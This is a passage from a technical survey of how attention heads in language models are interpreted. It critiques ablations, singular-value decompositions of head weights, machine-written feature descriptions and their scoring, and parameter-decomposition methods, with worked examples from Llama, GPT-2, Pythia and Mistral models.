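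Chen and colleagues object that a pattern may develop early in training and later stop being useful, but remain so entangled with the rest of the model that removing it still causes harm. So if a trained model fails without a head, that does not show that the model relies on the pattern in the head's attention map.

Even when removing a head shows that the model needs it, the result doesn't show what the model uses it for. In Ryu's test on GPT-2 small, one head in the first layer accounted for most of the effect on plausibility, but removing it made predictions worse everywhere. Removing a polysemantic head is also hard to interpret, since predictions on a sentence may get worse because of a behaviour the researcher wasn't studying. To test whether the model uses the link from "chased" to "dog", it helps to leave the head in place and move only that link's weight to a sink. The researcher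 can then compare the effect with that of moving an equal weight away from another word.

The choice of sentences matters as much for an intervention as for an attention map. If removing a head cuts accuracy from 90% to 50% on passives, and passives are 5% of the test sentences, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points and the head looks unimportant. If the researcher tests only passives, the head looks essential. An ablation can therefore be cherry-picked through the choice of sentences, and also through the choice of head. Arnold and Gröbner describe using a single set of 100 prompts both to choose one head out of 208 and to measure how far it shifted the output, so the head's effect on new prompts may be smaller.

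## Descriptions drawn from weights or written by machine

A head's weights are the same for every text, so a description based on them needn't depend on one convenient sentence. A language model can also describe thousands of components that nobody has time to browse. Both approaches remove some of the choices a researcher makes when illustrating a head with an attention map. But they still need text at some point, because a reader can't interpret a direction in a matrix until someone finds words that match it.

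### Splitting a head into paired directions

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, begin with the matrix that a head's query and key weights form together. They use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into a list of paired directions. Each pair has a direction $a_m$ for the attending token, a direction $b_m$ for the attended token and a strength $\lambda_m$. The head's score between two tokens is then a sum over the pairs:

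$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m \lambda_m\,(x_i\cdot a_m)(x_j\cdot b_m)$$

As an invented example, suppose one pair has a strength of 5, the vector at "pumpkin" measures 2 along $a_m$, and the vector at "Halloween" measures 1.5 along $b_m$. Their product is 15. If the query and key vectors have length 64, this is divided by 8, the square root of 64, to give about 1.9. That multiplies the attention weight on "Halloween" by about 6.5 relative to a word that measures 0 along $b_m$.

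Two negative numbers also have a positive product, so one pair of directions can link two unrelated combinations of words. Cho and colleagues therefore described each direction twice, once for each sign. They similarly split the OV circuit into directions that the head reads from the attended token and directions that it writes. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with 512 heads, they took the top three directions of each of the four types from every head, which gave 12,288 directions to describe, counting both signs.

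The equation has no term for distance, although Llama models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. As a result, two vectors that match well when the words are neighbours may match badly when the words are far apart. This omission is serious for a claim about verbs and subjects, because position is the main rival explanation.

### A holiday head that also responds to places

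To describe the directions, Cho and colleagues ran the model on 5 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each direction, a language model read the 16 texts that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. The researchers then tested the description by giving a model 28 texts, 8 that activate the direction and 20 random ones that don't, and having it use the description to pick out the 8.

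The score is F1, which combines the share of picks that are right (precision) with the share of activating texts found (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The paper gives 0.143 as the score for random prediction. A description vague enough to fit all 28 texts would score 0.44. The paper does not specify whether the 8 activating texts are separate from the 16 used to write the description, so the score may not measure how well the description fits new text.

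Head 25 of layer 11 has one pair of directions for holidays and another that mostly concerns places. The table shortens the machine's descriptions.

| Direction | Description | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday pair, attending token | Festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| Holiday pair, attended token | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Place pair, attending token | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
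| Place pair, attended token | "Inc", file extensions, and abbreviations such as NY and TX | 0.67 |
| Read from the attended token | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| Read from the attended token | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

Anyone who named this head after its holiday examples would have missed the second pair. But "place" describes the direction only loosely, because the direction also responds to "Inc" and file extensions.

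Cho and colleagues then set the strength of the holiday pair to zero. In their example text, the head's attention from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween" weakened. This shows that the pair contributed to the link, but not that "holidays" is the right description of the pair. The score is a sum, so removing a large positive term lowers it, whatever the term represents.

They interpret the link as turning an ordinary vegetable into a Halloween pumpkin. But the test measures attention rather than the model's output, and they show it only for selected texts. A broader test would remove the pair, run the model on a large sample, and list the links that weaken most. If many were unrelated to holidays, the description would be too narrow.

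The descriptions also cover the two ends of a link separately. If a head had one direction for verbs and another for nouns, the machine could describe both correctly without showing that each verb attends to its own subject. In "The dog near the cat moved", "dog" and "cat" are both nouns, so to separate them the noun direction would have to respond to something that earlier layers had stored at "dog", such as its role as the subject. A description based on the 16 strongest texts could easily leave that out.

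Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that some of these may respond to abstract or functional properties that a description based on particular words can't capture. Grammatical roles may be among these properties, so the method may work worst for the relations that attention maps most often illustrate. The researchers also warn that a high score doesn't show that a direction is meaningful, and that one direction may carry several meanings.

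They disclose that they used AI to identify features "suitable for illustrative examples", so the holiday head is a selected example, even though the decomposition didn't use a chosen sentence. But they released the descriptions for all the heads of Llama 3.2-1B, so readers can look beyond the published table. The scores don't show how well the descriptions work in questions, passives or other sentence types.

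Another of their results shows that the top pair alone may reveal little about a head's behaviour. For every pair of heads in Llama 3.2-1B, they measured how similar the heads' top directions were and how similar their attention maps were on 256 sentences. The two measures were only slightly correlated. The correlation was statistically significant, but with 130,816 pairs of heads, even a very weak one can be.

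Cho and colleagues also tested animacy without using the descriptions. They placed a noun before "who" or "which" and measured how much the noun changed the second word's effect on the model's answers. In layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, animate nouns such as "student" changed the effect of "who" more than that of "which". This fits the grammar, but the test used bare word sequences and measured a whole layer, so it doesn't identify a head that links verbs to animate subjects.

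### High scores from random models

Cho and colleagues' warning about high scores draws on *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The study trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then did the same for versions of those models with random weights. If descriptions score well only when a model has learned something, descriptions for the random models should score much lower.

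The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each feature from its top-activating examples. In the main test, called fuzzing, the Llama model received texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

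In the largest model, the curves for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap between them was larger in the smaller models. A control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the same word had no consistent representation. This control scored close to guessing.

Heap and colleagues also report scores for some features of the largest model. Sixteen features from the trained version score between 0.625 and 0.993, with a mean of 0.85, while four from early layers of the control score between 0.46 and 0.57. The examples show how a description can go wrong.

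| Feature from | Strongest examples | Machine's description |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Kreep, Kreikas, Kregen | Words starting with "Re", often about repetition or return |
| Random weights | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
| Random weights | "tasks" in three texts | Nouns mostly about tasks, responsibilities or jobs |

The description in the first row scored 0.961, although the printed examples all contain names that start with "Kre" and have nothing to do with repetition. The description was probably close enough for the judge to recognise the marked fragments among unrelated tokens. A score like this shows that a description helps separate the examples in the test, which it can do even if it is wrong about the meaning.

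The random models do well mainly because a feature can respond to a single token. Random weights still give the token "tasks" a consistent vector, and a description of a feature that responds only to "tasks" is easy to write and score. The trained model has such features too, but its later layers also have features that respond to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Their measure was entropy, which is close to zero for a feature that responds to a single token. Entropy tended to stay low in the random models but rose through the layers of the trained one. Two example features in its first layer had values of 0.009 and 0.050, compared with 0.738 and 0.448 for two in a late layer.

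The study shows that a good average score is not enough to establish that descriptions capture learned behaviour. It doesn't claim that features of trained models are meaningless, and it tests features rather than attention heads. Because it averages over a broad sample of web text, it also leaves open whether the descriptions hold for different sentence types.

### Machine-written captions for attention

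A program can also prompt a language model to describe attention in the form used for heads, "attends to X from Y". OpenAI wrote such a program for its Transformer Debugger, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal features of language models, lists it among its description methods. The listing links to the program and says it uses the default prompts, but doesn't explain how examples are chosen for the describing model. Each published description appears beside one short text.

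The listing's 20 recent descriptions all describe features rather than whole heads. Seventeen of those features come from the vectors that pass between layers, and they don't attend from one token to another. A description such as "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'" therefore has the wrong form for them, even if it fits the text "I love my iPhone more than my Android".

At least three of the descriptions cannot be true of attention in Gemma-2B. They describe attention from the start-of-text marker to later words, such as the beginnings of names, but Gemma-2B is a decoder, so the first token can attend only to itself.

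The description also depends on which model writes it. For one feature, shown with a sentence about Standard & Poor's and India, GPT-3.5 described attention to sovereign credit ratings, while GPT-4o described attention to financial organisations from their ratings. Both descriptions sound reasonable beside that sentence, but they predict different links in other texts.

Neuronpedia also has pages for the sparse autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. A feature in these autoencoders can be spread over several heads. Feature 9512 in layer 7 has two machine-written descriptions on the site. In one, "this attention head" attends to verbs from later verbs that complete a phrase or clause. In the other, the feature represents the word "go".

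Each of the layer's 12 heads has a share of between 6% and 10% in this feature, so no single head dominates. The dashboard sample contains 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, but the page lists no known activations, so readers have no examples to check either description against.

A better test would use the description to predict attention in new sentences. For example, a description might say that verbs attend to earlier verbs whose phrase they complete. If so, "chase" should attend to "wanted" in "The dog wanted to chase the ball", but "slept" should not attend to "barked" in "The dog that barked slept", even though "barked" is the nearest earlier verb. A second language model could mark the predicted words without seeing the attention weights, and the researcher could then compare them with the words the head attends to.

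Like the treebank counts, this test would need a positional baseline and a separate score for each sentence type. It should also include weak responses, as HeadVis does.

### Pooling many outputs from the same head

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) analyses a head's outputs on many texts together instead of describing the head from a single text. The method looks for a small set of words that accounts for these outputs, using the same directions the model uses to turn its final vectors into word predictions.

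The method starts with the whole output and adds one word at a time. If $r_s$ is the part of the head's output on text $s$ that the chosen words don't yet explain, and $d_j$ is the direction for word $j$, the next word is

$$\arg\max_j \sum_{s=1}^{n}|d_j\cdot r_s|$$

The method then recalculates the best combination of the words chosen so far, subtracts it from the outputs, and repeats the search. The sum covers all the texts, so a word that matches the head's output on only one text is unlikely to rank first.

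Applied to Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, the method gave these top words for two heads:

- Head 14 of layer 25: December, July, April, October and February.
- Head 27 of layer 18: COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton.

Basile and colleagues labelled the first head "Months" and the second "Politics". The first label is hard to dispute, but "people and events in the news" would fit the second head about as well as "Politics" does. Both heads come from a table of "selected" heads, so they don't show how many heads produce such coherent lists.

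The researchers also tested whether the heads they selected affect the model's answers. Using training questions, they ranked heads by how much of their output country names could explain, then reversed the output of the top heads on separate test questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

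Another experiment used a list of toxic words to choose 32 heads. Reversing these heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of the usual level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. For randomly chosen heads, the figures were 113% and 95%. Toxic words that were not on the list also became less frequent.

These controls are strong evidence that the selected heads influence particular topics. But the results depend on the word list, and Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the choice of heads. The method also describes what a head writes, not where it attends, so it wouldn't show whether a head that writes month names reads them from a date, a holiday or a question about the calendar.

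For Mistral-7B's word lists, the researchers averaged the head's output over all the tokens in each prompt, which removes any difference between verbs, subjects and objects. Every prompt was a question preceded by the same instruction to answer in one to three words, so the analysis covers very few sentence types even though it pools many texts.

### Components that cross the boundaries between heads

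Attention heads are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but the model's computation may not be organised by head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simpler components, each of which can extend across all six heads in a layer.

Each component is the product of two vectors, one determining what the component responds to and the other what it produces. A training procedure looks for components that add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed at any one token. The model must also keep working when any combination of the unneeded components is partly or fully removed, which the procedure tests by searching for the most damaging removals.

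The resulting decomposition has about 10,000 components in use, and an average of 205 of them matter at any one position. When the researchers kept only the components marked as at all important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up much worse against a long search for damaging removals than against a short one, so these components describe how the model works only imperfectly.

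Every query and key component in layer 1 is spread across more than one head. A query component that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs interacts with two key components, one that responds to "it" and one that responds to words that often come before these verbs, such as "there" and "it". The paper uses these interactions to study how existential constructions, such as "There is a ghost", differ from expletive ones, such as "It is raining", where "it" refers to nothing.

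The paper describes the interaction between the verb component and the "it" component as a detector for "it" with one of these verbs. That description is narrower than "finds the subject", but may be broader than "finds expletives". In "The dog found a ball. It is red", "it" refers to the ball, so a true expletive detector should respond less to this sentence than to "It is raining". "It rained" would test whether the detector misses some expletives, because its "it" is expletive but the sentence has no form of "to be".

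This analysis includes the distance between tokens, which the simple singular-vector equation leaves out. One query component and one key component interact most strongly over short distances, and both matter at more than 96% of tokens. They appear to produce the attention to recent tokens that several heads share.

The researchers tested whether components respond to coherent sets of examples. They gave a language model several texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The components did about as well as features from two other methods trained in the usual way. However, the test doesn't score different sentence types separately.

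The machine-written labels had limits here too. They missed a positional pattern in two query components, which activate mainly on the tokens immediately after the first token of a text. Other components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or negative. Replacing heads with smaller components therefore doesn't guarantee that each component has a single role.
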